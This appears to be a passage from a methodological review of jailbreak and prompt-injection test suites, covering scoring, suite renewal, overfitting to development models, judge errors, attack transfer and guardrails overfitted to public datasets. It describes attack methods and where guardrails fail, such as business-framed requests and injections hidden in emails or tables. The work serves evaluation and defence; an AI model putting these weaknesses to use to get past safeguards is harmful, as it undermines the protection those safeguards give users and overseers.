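$$\mathrm{OSV}_A=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\big(R_{B,A}-R_{A,B}\big)$$

Here $R_{B,A}$ is the average number of rounds that model $B$ needs to jailbreak model $A$, and $N$ is the number of models. A model scores well if it takes few rounds to jailbreak other models and they take many rounds to jailbreak it.

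The first half of the formula measures robustness, but the second half measures skill at attacking other models. On misinformation, the eight attackers needed 31.0 rounds in total to jailbreak Vicuna 7B and 30.7 to jailbreak Gemini. Yet Gemini ranked fourth and Vicuna last, because Vicuna was a poor attacker. Llama 2 7B lost points for sometimes refusing to give feedback on how to improve an attack, although its developers wanted it to refuse to help with jailbreaks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues argue that a model that can find weaknesses in others is better able to resist attacks itself. That may be true, but the defensive totals already show how well each model resisted.

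In *JailBound* (November 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues automate the writing of test items. They describe each item by a category of harm, a setting such as medicine or finance, and a type of attack. Their twelve categories, ten settings and nine types allow 1,080 combinations, of which they use 169. They fine-tuned a language model on about 100,000 public jailbreak examples to write prompts for any combination, so they can extend the suite by naming a new combination. The full set has 26,554 items, and the tests cover 46 models.

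Most of the scores are based on far fewer prompts, one for each of the 169 combinations. With 169 prompts, an ASR near 50% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, compared with 4.4 points for Jailbreak Distillation's 500 prompts. Wu and colleagues average over three runs, which reduces some of the noise but doesn't add combinations.

Wu and colleagues improve each prompt with gradient search before using it. For open models, they repeat the search on every target. They also run it once on Qwen2.5-14B and give the finished prompts to other models, as with a frozen suite. Some models went through both versions:

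| Target | ASR, search repeated on this model | ASR, prompts from Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.8% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 35.7% |

The frozen prompts were 14 to 27 points weaker against all four models, a drop too consistent to be chance. The ranking of the models also changed. Mistral looks the most robust when each model is tested on attacks generated for it, but not when all four are tested on the same attacks. This change could be chance, because the differences between the models are close to the margin of error.

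In JailBound, Wu and colleagues ran one search for the prompts most likely to succeed and another for prompts where a small change would flip the model between refusing and complying. The first search did better on the development model, Qwen2.5-14B, at 71.6% against 48.4%, but its prompts did worse than the second search's on every model they were transferred to. Success on one development model can therefore be a poor guide to success on others. Jailbreak Distillation reduces this risk by favouring prompts that work on several development models.

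### The case for renewing a suite

A frozen suite wears out through contamination, when its prompts get into training data, and through saturation, when nearly every model gets nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues argue that rerunning an automatic pipeline, with new ingredients or just new random choices, solves both problems. The argument needs four premises:

1. Models do better on published prompts than their real robustness warrants.
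2. Rerunning the pipeline is cheap.
3. The new prompts are hard enough to challenge and separate current models.
4. The new prompts differ enough from the old ones that training on the old ones gives little advantage.

The premise about published prompts is plausible. Rerunning the pipeline takes much less human work than writing 500 prompts, but it can take a lot of computing time. AutoDAN-Turbo would have needed more than seven days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, even at half the recommended length, so Zhang and colleagues shortened the run further. Outsiders also need the code, but in April 2026 the project's repository offered the finished prompts and still listed the code as forthcoming. Publishing the prompts first exposes the suite to contamination before others can generate replacements. Maple and colleagues similarly criticise Jailbreak Distillation for not weighing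 the release of its prompts and judge against the risk of misuse and gaming.

Whether new prompts are hard enough depends mostly on the attack methods. Zhang and colleagues show that effectiveness on held-out models rises as they add development models and attacks. This supports renewing a suite with new models and attacks, but it doesn't show that the same ones will keep working. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that a method called LLM-Adaptive succeeded on more than 90% of HarmBench goals against older Qwen and Mistral models, and on none against o1-mini and Claude 3.7. Success rates for another method, ReNeLLM, fell less, from 82% and 85% on the older models to 68.5% and 79.5% on the newer ones. In November 2026, *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested four established attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found that they either failed or were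 stopped before the model processed them. A new attack still worked to some extent.

A suite made by rerunning only the failed methods would be saturated on release, even with new random choices. The pipeline stays useful only if researchers keep supplying attacks that work or a generator such as DARWIN-Attack finds them automatically.

A test suite also needs new attack methods, not only new goals. The same survey reran nine attacks on a new set of goals. The average attack success rate rose from 18% to 26% against o1-mini and from 20% to 22% against Claude 3.7, although the rates of individual attacks against Claude 3.7 rose or fell by as much as 43 points. LLM-Adaptive still never succeeded against o1-mini.

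### Is a new batch really new?

Zhang and colleagues made a second suite that shared no prompts with the first. The two suites put 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order, a rank correlation of 0.82. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a lucky choice of prompts. But two batches of close paraphrases would match at least as well, so the result isn't evidence that the second suite's attacks would work on a model trained on the first.

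Changing only the random choices leaves several parts of the pipeline the same. The 200 goals have been public since Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024, so a model that learned to refuse those requests keeps its advantage in every edition. PAP uses the same five persuasion techniques for every goal. Red Queen places each goal in the same five-turn story, so a rerun would produce nearly the same conversations. Even AutoDAN-Turbo, which invents its own strategies, produced few new ones after its first 300 rounds of search, according to Zhang and colleagues.

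Generators that train on their own successes have a different problem, which is that their attacks often lack variety. *Active Attacks* (2025) compares several of them and finds that most settle on a few easy kinds of attack. Even one with a reward for novelty wrote prompts in only a single category of harm, while the paper's own method reached six of eleven. Retraining such a generator from scratch might produce different kinds of attack, but another batch from the same trained attacker would mostly repeat the old ones.

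JailBound's items may also be less new than they look. Wu and colleagues trained their generator on public jailbreaks and removed only exact duplicates between its training and test data. They deliberately kept similar prompts so that the generator would learn different ways of expressing the same intent. If a target model was trained on the same public collections, its training data may therefore include prompts very similar to the test items.

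So rerunning the generator with new random choices protects against a model that has memorised particular prompts, but much less against one that has learned to recognise five persuasion techniques. The second model is more robust to those techniques, but its score does not measure robustness to jailbreaks in general.

Comparing the wording of two editions can catch paraphrases. One suitable measure is the average cosine similarity between a new attack and a fixed set of reference attacks, which *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* uses during training. But two prompts can use different words and exploit the same weakness. A better test would be to train a guardrail on the first edition, then compare how often it blocks the second edition with how often it blocks attacks from a method that neither edition used. If it blocked 95% of the second edition and 40% of the other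 attacks, the second edition would differ from the first in little more than wording. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test.

Changing the goals and attack methods, as well as the random choices, can make a renewed suite more novel. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows one way to automate both changes. A language model first writes a varied list of goals, and an attacker is then rewarded for attacks that succeed and differ from its earlier attempts. Changing the goals and methods also makes editions harder to compare. If a model's ASR falls from 60% on one edition to 40% on the next, the new edition may simply be easier to resist.

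## When a generated suite is overfitted to the defences it was built on

One edition of a suite may be easier to resist than another because its prompts worked against the development models but few others. Such a suite is overfitted, meaning that a second run, or an equally sensible choice of other development models, would have given noticeably different scores or a different ranking.

This can happen in three ways:

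- A weak prompt succeeds once by luck, and the makers keep it.
- A prompt exploits a weakness that only the development models have.
- The judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, and the makers keep the prompt that drew it.

Let $A_{\text{sel}}$ be the ASR of the kept prompts at the moment of selection, $A_{\text{rerun}}$ their ASR when the same development models answer them again, and $A_{\text{new}}$ their ASR on other models that are equally robust. Then

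$$A_{\text{sel}}-A_{\text{new}}=(A_{\text{sel}}-A_{\text{rerun}})+(A_{\text{rerun}}-A_{\text{new}})$$

The drop from selection to rerun is due to luck. The drop from rerun to new models comes from weaknesses specific to the development models. This second drop is hard to measure because nobody knows in advance which other models are equally robust. Judge errors can affect all three figures, so finding them requires a more reliable judge, usually a person.

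Some prompts enter a suite only because they succeeded by luck. These weak prompts lower every new model's score, but they are roughly fair between models. Prompts that exploit weaknesses peculiar to the development models are less fair, because they make those models and their relatives look worse than other models. Judge errors count against any model whose harmless replies the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

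### How selection keeps lucky prompts

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 prompts. On any one try, 100 strong prompts succeed 80% of the time and 900 weak ones succeed 5% of the time. The makers try each prompt once and keep the ones that succeed. On average they keep 80 strong prompts and 45 weak ones, 125 in all. Every one of these has a perfect record, but on a rerun only about 53% will succeed:

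$$\frac{80\times 0.8+45\times 0.05}{125}=0.53$$

If the makers instead require a prompt to succeed on both of two development models, and the two results are independent, they keep 64 strong prompts and about 2 weak ones. These 66 succeed about 77% of the time on a rerun. The stricter rule discards 36 of the 100 strong prompts, compared with 20 under the looser rule.

Extra tries have the opposite effect. If the makers try each prompt ten times on one model and keep any that succeeds at least once, they keep nearly all the strong prompts but also 361 weak ones.

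| Rule for keeping a prompt | Strong prompts kept | Weak prompts kept | Success on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on its only try | 80 | 45 | 53% |
| Succeeds on each of two models | 64 | 2 | 77% |
| Succeeds at least once in ten tries | 100 | 361 | 21% |

A public competition gives a rough idea of how much an attack's success depends on luck. In the competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people wrote prompt injections against 13 models. The organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded at least once, including on the models they had originally succeeded against, and many failed. The rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, and about the same for some of the weakest models. Although people wrote these attacks, a generator that stops at its first success selects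 attacks in the same way.

An attack generator can also appear to improve when it has only been lucky. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that, in tests of monitors that watch for misuse, automatically rewriting attacks in several adaptive steps led to no more jailbreaks than simply repeating the first step.

### When the development models share weaknesses

Requiring success on two models works well in the example because a strong prompt is strong everywhere. Suppose instead that only 50 of the 100 strong prompts work on all models. The other 50 exploit a weakness of one model family, so they succeed 80% of the time on its members and 5% of the time on other models. The choice of development models now matters a lot:

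| Development models | Prompts kept | ASR on a new model from the family | ASR on a new model from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the family | 66 | 77% | 41% |
| One from the family, one from elsewhere | 36 | 75% | 71% |

When the two development models come from the same family, the suite does as well on a rerun as before, at 77%. But a model from outside the family seems far more robust than one from within it, even though it may have just as many weaknesses of its own that nobody looked for.

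Researchers who test language understanding ran into this problem before anyone built jailbreak suites this way. Models had begun to score so well on standard tests that test makers removed the items that a chosen model, called the adversary, could easily answer. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects comparisons between models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four tests, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about common sense, and filtered each with 18 adversaries in turn. The filter trains simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the items, removes the items that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats. Phang and colleagues then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining items.

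The filtered tests were harder for every model. On one of the sentence tests, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, not far above chance. But a model's score dropped more if it came from the same pretrained model as the adversary. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the adversary shared its base model, and none rose.

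Even apart from this effect, the ranking changed with the adversary. Some of that change is probably noise. On the sentence tests, filtering with strong adversaries left the models' scores within a range of about ten points, where a few items can change the order. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

Filtering also selected items that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each item in the two sentence tests, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the items that survived. Some of these items may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a varied group of adversaries might reduce the extra harm to any one of them. But it wouldn't remove the disputed items, because every adversary tended to select them.

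### Judge errors that survive selection

A jailbreak suite has a similar problem with its judge. Random judging errors are another form of luck, and a rerun removes most of them. But if the judge consistently misclassifies a certain kind of reply as a successful jailbreak, the error will recur on every rerun and every development model, and a prompt that draws such replies will look like an excellent attack.

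In an extreme example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. A judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases across three models. A language model that also rated how specific and convincing the replies were counted it as successful in only 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A suite builder using the phrase-matching judge would have kept nearly all of these prompts, and their apparent success on three models would have seemed reassuring.

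Language models can struggle as judges too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on replies to several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because another judge had already marked every reply as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't show how judges perform in general. But people who build suites also use replies that a judge has marked as harmful to decide which prompts to keep.

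Adding more judges may not help much, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes, much as related development models share weaknesses. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, far below chance, on replies that the other three had all misjudged.

Having people check the most successful prompts is probably a better remedy. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, did this for ordinary questions. It screened 2,200 generated questions with four models and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at least half of the models got wrong, since a question that every model misses may be ambiguous or invalid rather than difficult. For a jailbreak suite, the equivalent is to read the replies to the prompts that succeeded against every development model.

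### Bias checks in Jailbreak Distillation

The four development models in Jailbreak Distillation come from three families, which should limit the harm to any one of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing a family, rebuilding the suite and running it on larger or newer models from that family. If the original suite had relied on weaknesses peculiar to the family, these models should have done much better on the rebuilt one. The changes were small:

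| Family removed | Model tested | Original ASR | ASR on rebuilt suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

All four changes are in the direction expected from overfitting, but none is larger than 1.6 points. Having fewer development models also makes a suite weaker in general, so an unrelated model's ASR would probably have fallen a little too. Zhang and colleagues don't report the changes for unrelated models, so their results don't separate the two effects.

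Three of the four models are also so easy to jailbreak that most prompts from any source work on them. The model with circuit breakers is a harder test. Its ASR fell by a fifth, from about 35 successful prompts out of 500 to 28, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of ten evaluation models changed. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which for ten models is

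$$\tau=1-\frac{2d}{45}$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs, out of 45, that change order. Removing the Llama family changed the order of three pairs ($\tau=0.867$), and removing Gemma or OLMo changed two ($\tau=0.911$). For comparison, the second suite described earlier, which shared no prompts with the first, changed four. So removing a family disturbed the ranking no more than picking new prompts did, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend much on any one of these families.

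Two more results suggest that the suites aren't badly overfitted to their development models. Ten of 13 held-out models had a higher ASR than the development models' average, although that average includes Llama 2 7B, an unusually cautious model. Zhang and colleagues also took conversations that one of their attack methods had built on each development model and tried them on the others. The attacks weren't notably more successful on the models they came from, even though the conversations contain those models' own replies.

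These results look much better than those of Phang and colleagues, which may be due to the difference in method. Phang and colleagues filtered with one adversary at a time, while Zhang and colleagues favoured prompts that worked on several families. Prompts that exploit one family's quirks would mostly fail on the others.

But the checks changed only the development models and the prompts. The attack methods, the 200 seed goals and the judge stayed the same. All four methods behind the single-prompt suite also used the same language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to write some or all of their attacks. If a developer had trained a model to recognise Mixtral's style of disguise, or if the judge regularly misjudged one model's replies, every version of the suite would be wrong in the same way and the rankings would still agree. The development models left after each removal were all small open models,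 so the checks can't show what results a suite built on more robust models would have given.

### When attacks transfer between models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They collected ten replies to each prompt and defined its strength on a model as the judge's average score for those replies. Prompts that were strong on one model were more likely to work on others, especially similar ones.

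They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model, they found every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in the model's internal representations. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

or the share of neighbouring pairs that the two models have in common. Strength on one model was always a good guide to success on another when the two were very similar. For less similar models it was sometimes a good guide and sometimes not.

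An experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that similarity between models' representations is a cause of jailbreak transfer. They trained each of three models to imitate how a model from another family replied to 52,000 harmless instructions. This made the imitator's representations more like the imitated model's, with similarity rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the imitated model, even though the training had included none of the imitated model's replies to harmful requests.

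Suite builders therefore can't rely on names alone to tell which models are related, since a model that has learned from another company's model may share its weaknesses. The result also supports selecting prompts by their average success over several replies, because a single success may be luck. Angell and colleagues warn, however, that weak judges make attacks seem to transfer better than they do.

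Transfer also depends on how robust the original target was. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 44 sampled attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. Competitors could reuse a successful strategy on several models, which probably makes transfer look somewhat easier than it is.

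Other studies find the same asymmetry:

- *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model.
- *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about another public competition, also finds that attacks on robust models transfer better, and that models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses.
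- *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) finds partial, one-directional transfer for attacks that a program evolved. The largest open model in the study was much less vulnerable to attacks developed on the others.

A suite built only on weak models can therefore be a poor test of a robust one. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 2.5% on the full set of 2,679 competition attacks, or about 67 successes. At least 22 of these must have come from the 44 attacks that had already beaten it, because those attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time when rerun. So less than 2% of the attacks produced about a third or more of the successes. A suite without them would have made the model look even more robust.

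Freezing the attacks also changed the ranking of the weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR in the live competition, at 8.5%, but its ASR on the frozen attacks was 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). The live and frozen rates measure different things, since competitors chose their own targets and most of their attempts failed. Still, the ranking also changed in JailBound when Wu and colleagues froze their prompts.

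The obvious remedy is to include at least one robust model among the development models. This slows the search because successes are rarer. Each success is also more likely to have taken many tries, so the makers should rerun those attacks before keeping them. Using a variety of development models also helps. The attacker in GPT-Red, for example, trains against several defenders at once.

### How to check a suite for overfitting

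The easiest check is to rerun the finished suite on the models it was developed against, to measure how much of its original success was luck. A person should also read a sample of the replies scored as successful, to look for errors by the judge.

Finding peculiar weaknesses takes a second suite, built on different development models with the same methods, goals and budget. Suppose the makers build suite $S_A$ on family A and suite $S_B$ on family B, then test a new model from each family, $a$ and $b$, on both. The extra harm to relatives is

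$$H=\big[\mathrm{ASR}(a;S_A)-\mathrm{ASR}(b;S_A)\big]-\big[\mathrm{ASR}(a;S_B)-\mathrm{ASR}(b;S_B)\big]$$

If model $a$ is less robust than $b$, its ASR will be higher on both suites, and the difference cancels out of $H$. A difference in how hard the two suites are to resist also cancels out. In the earlier example, a suite built on two models from one family had an ASR of 77% on another model from that family and 41% on a model from a different family. If a suite built on the second family had an ASR of 41% on the first of these models and 77% on the second, $H$ would be 72 points. If neither suite favoured either family, $H$ would be about zero.

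A version that takes less work uses a single suite. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the families that helped to filter its questions with three general-purpose models from other families. It also checks whether a model that took part in the filtering scores differently from others in its family. The comparison within families is more useful, because a gap between families may just reflect a real difference in safety.

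A matrix of source models against target models shows in more detail how attacks transfer. Each row holds the attacks found on one model, each column shows how well attacks work on one target, and the diagonal shows how well they work when rerun on the model they came from. A diagonal value well below 100% is a sign that some attacks first succeeded by luck. If attacks work much better on their source model than on others of similar robustness, they probably exploit weaknesses peculiar to it. High values among models of the same family suggest shared weaknesses, and a row of high values suggests attacks that work widely. The makers can use the matrix to choose development models before they build the suite. It needs many queries because every attack has to run on every model, and several times if the makers want to distinguish weak attacks from those that failed by chance.

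The makers of a suite can use fresh seed goals to test whether the results depend on the requests they happened to choose. They could build a suite from 150 of 200 goals, then run the same process on the other 50 and compare the rankings. They should also run the 50 goals undisguised, because the new requests may be easier or harder to refuse. Changes in a single attack's ASR aren't very informative, because new goals can raise or lower it a lot, as in the survey described earlier.

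Even if the ranking stays the same on new goals, the suite may be overfitted to its attack methods. To test for that, the makers would have to leave one method out of the suite and check whether that method's attacks rank the models in the same order as the rest of the suite.

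## When a defence is overfitted to a public test suite

A sound suite can still give a misleading score if the defence is overfitted to it. Suppose the library's guardrail blocks 95% of the attacks in a public suite but only 70% of new attacks that other people write with the same methods. Based on the public score, the library would expect 5 in 100 new attacks to get through, but 30 would.

This can happen in three ways:

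- After contamination, the guardrail recognises the suite's prompts from its training data but may miss a rewording.
- The defence relies on the style of a dataset. If every attack in the training data came from a web form and every harmless question came from the library's inbox, the guardrail could learn to block web forms.
- The developers keep adjusting the defence and release whichever version scores best. If twenty versions each block 80% of such attacks and differ only by luck, the best will probably score about 87% on a suite of 100 prompts.

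A lower score on new attacks doesn't prove overfitting, because the new attacks may be of a different kind. Let $D_{\text{pub}}$ be the share of public attacks that a defence stops, $D_{\text{new}}$ the share of new attacks it stops, and $D_{\text{match}}$ the share it would stop in a fresh set of the same kind as the public one. Then

$$D_{\text{pub}}-D_{\text{new}}=(D_{\text{pub}}-D_{\text{match}})+(D_{\text{match}}-D_{\text{new}})$$

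Only the first bracket measures overfitting, since the second measures the change in the kind of attack. Researchers often report only the left-hand side because they have no matched set.

### Classifiers that recognise the dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied the problem of dataset style by training classifiers to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. The study used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and attempts to extract a secret password. The main classifiers were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside a language model as it reads the prompt.

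Fomin measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Ordinary cross-validation divides the prompts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been tested on. Each part contains prompts from every dataset. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one.

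| Model that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of pairs ranked the wrong way round rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and the AUC on those was 0.997, so the common precaution of using official test sets didn't reveal the problem. The drop in accuracy varied a lot between datasets. It was 25.4 percentage points on one general collection of prompt injections and only 1.2 on another.

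A probe can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because many datasets contain only one kind of prompt. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. In Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, every prompt comes with the same instruction to keep the password secret. A probe that flagged this instruction would classify all of Mosscap correctly without using the attacks. When Fomin left Mosscap out of the training data, accuracy on it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%.

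The reverse happened with ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of these test emails, while a probe trained without any Enron emails wrongly flagged 17.4%. Most of the emails left in the second probe's training data probably contained injections, so it may have learned to treat emails as suspicious.

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, while always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. A prompt's source dataset is therefore easy to identify, but this doesn't show that the probes use that information.

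To look for direct signs of use, Fomin broke the model's internal state into features that are meant to be easier to interpret, and checked how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ is left out, its retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention fell below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. For Llama, the share rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. Removing Llama's 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

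None of the seven standard fixes that Fomin tried came close to closing the gap:

| Fix | Change in leave-one-dataset-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, but more mildly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
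| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Switch off the shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the loss of 1.75 points suggests that the signals for identifying the dataset and detecting an attack overlap. This makes sense, because an attempt to extract a password is part of what identifies a prompt as coming from a password-extraction dataset.

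The same overlap makes the gap hard to interpret. Leaving out Mosscap removes its style from the training data but also removes the only examples of password extraction, so some of the drop is due to a kind of attack the probe had never seen. Some may also come from how Fomin calculated the AUC, by pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes. The best threshold varied widely between them, so an attack scored by one probe can rank below a benign prompt scored by another, even if both probes rank their own prompts well.

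The average gap may also be too small, because some benign datasets were easy under both methods and pulled it down. On five datasets that mix attacks with benign prompts, accuracy fell by 12.5 points. The results are strong evidence that ordinary cross-validation is too optimistic, but they don't give a precise estimate of overfitting.

### Qwen3Guard and the 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may be overfitted to public benchmarks, perhaps through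 contamination, and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

Contamination is plausible because many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so developers could easily have trained on them. But the two groups of prompts also differ in other ways.

One difference between the public and new groups is their share of harmless prompts. The rows of Young's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but its stated totals are 1,445 and 510. The totals are probably right, because LlamaGuard-3-8B's overall accuracy of 48.4% fits 510 harmless prompts and would have been 51.6% with 610. If so, the public group contained 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new group contained 135 and 10.

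This mix can produce a large gap without any overfitting. A guardrail that never blocked anything would classify 38% of the public prompts correctly, but only 7% of the new ones.

Young's figures are detailed enough to estimate results for the harmful prompts alone, but only as ranges, because Young doesn't report how each guardrail did on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, all public prompts | Accuracy, all new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
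|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in Young's comparison almost disappears. The model caught few harmful prompts of either kind. Qwen3Guard still drops by between 53 and 62 points, so harmless prompts can't explain its drop.

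Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was the most consistent of the ten guardrails, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. A small gap between scores on public and unseen prompts is worth little without a good score, because a guardrail that blocked prompts at random would have no gap.

The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Of the 800 harmful public prompts, 700 were jailbreaks from two collections and 100 were plain requests. More than half of the new ones present a request as business or research. In one of Young's examples, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a database. In another, the user asks what protects a company against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Without more context, a guardrail could reasonably let the second question through.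 Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but that doesn't show that the guardrails' own policies forbid such questions.

Even the best guardrail caught only 25% of the business prompts. Some of these prompts may be difficult, or fall outside what the guardrails' developers meant to block. Young acknowledges that a change in the kind of prompt could explain the gap, and that writing the new prompts for the study may have favoured attacks that seemed likely to work. Qwen3Guard did much worse on these prompts, but nobody can tell from the data how much of the difference is due to overfitting.

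### A detector that fell from a perfect score to zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger drop. They measured detectors by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector from the security company Protect AI scored an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise to newer attacks.

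The 200 prompts, however, are 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, not the kind of attack that the detector was built to find. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the detector finds prompt injections in English and "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain request for malware contains neither a hidden instruction nor a disguise, so an injection detector that lets it through is working as intended. *BELLS-O* (2026), another comparison of safeguards, avoids this problem by testing each specialised detector only on its primary use.

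Fomin tested the same detector, and it again caught none of the plain harmful requests. But it did catch 73.6% of the jailbreaks, so it hadn't stopped detecting attacks in general.

The zero is also mislabelled in the table as the detector's best F1 over all thresholds. Flagging all 200 prompts would have given a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667, so the best F1 can't be zero. It must come from a single strict threshold, at which the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones. Neves and colleagues' own detector, GuardNet, had a best F1 of 0.714 on this test, only slightly better than flagging everything, and wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

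GuardNet may be a better example of overfitting than the detector it was compared with. Neves and colleagues scored at least eight versions on the same 50 prompts. Raising the final version's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 on those prompts from 0.77 to 0.92. This tuning probably explains some of the later fall to 0.714, although the switch to plain requests must have contributed too. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 prompts may repeat known attack patterns and warn against choosing a threshold on the final test set.

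Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, reports that Protect AI's detector had an AUC of 0.986 on a public set of jailbreaks. Protect AI lists that set among the detector's training data, so the score is weak evidence of how well it detects new attacks. On injections hidden in emails and tables, the kind of attack it was built to detect, its AUC was between 0.42 and 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

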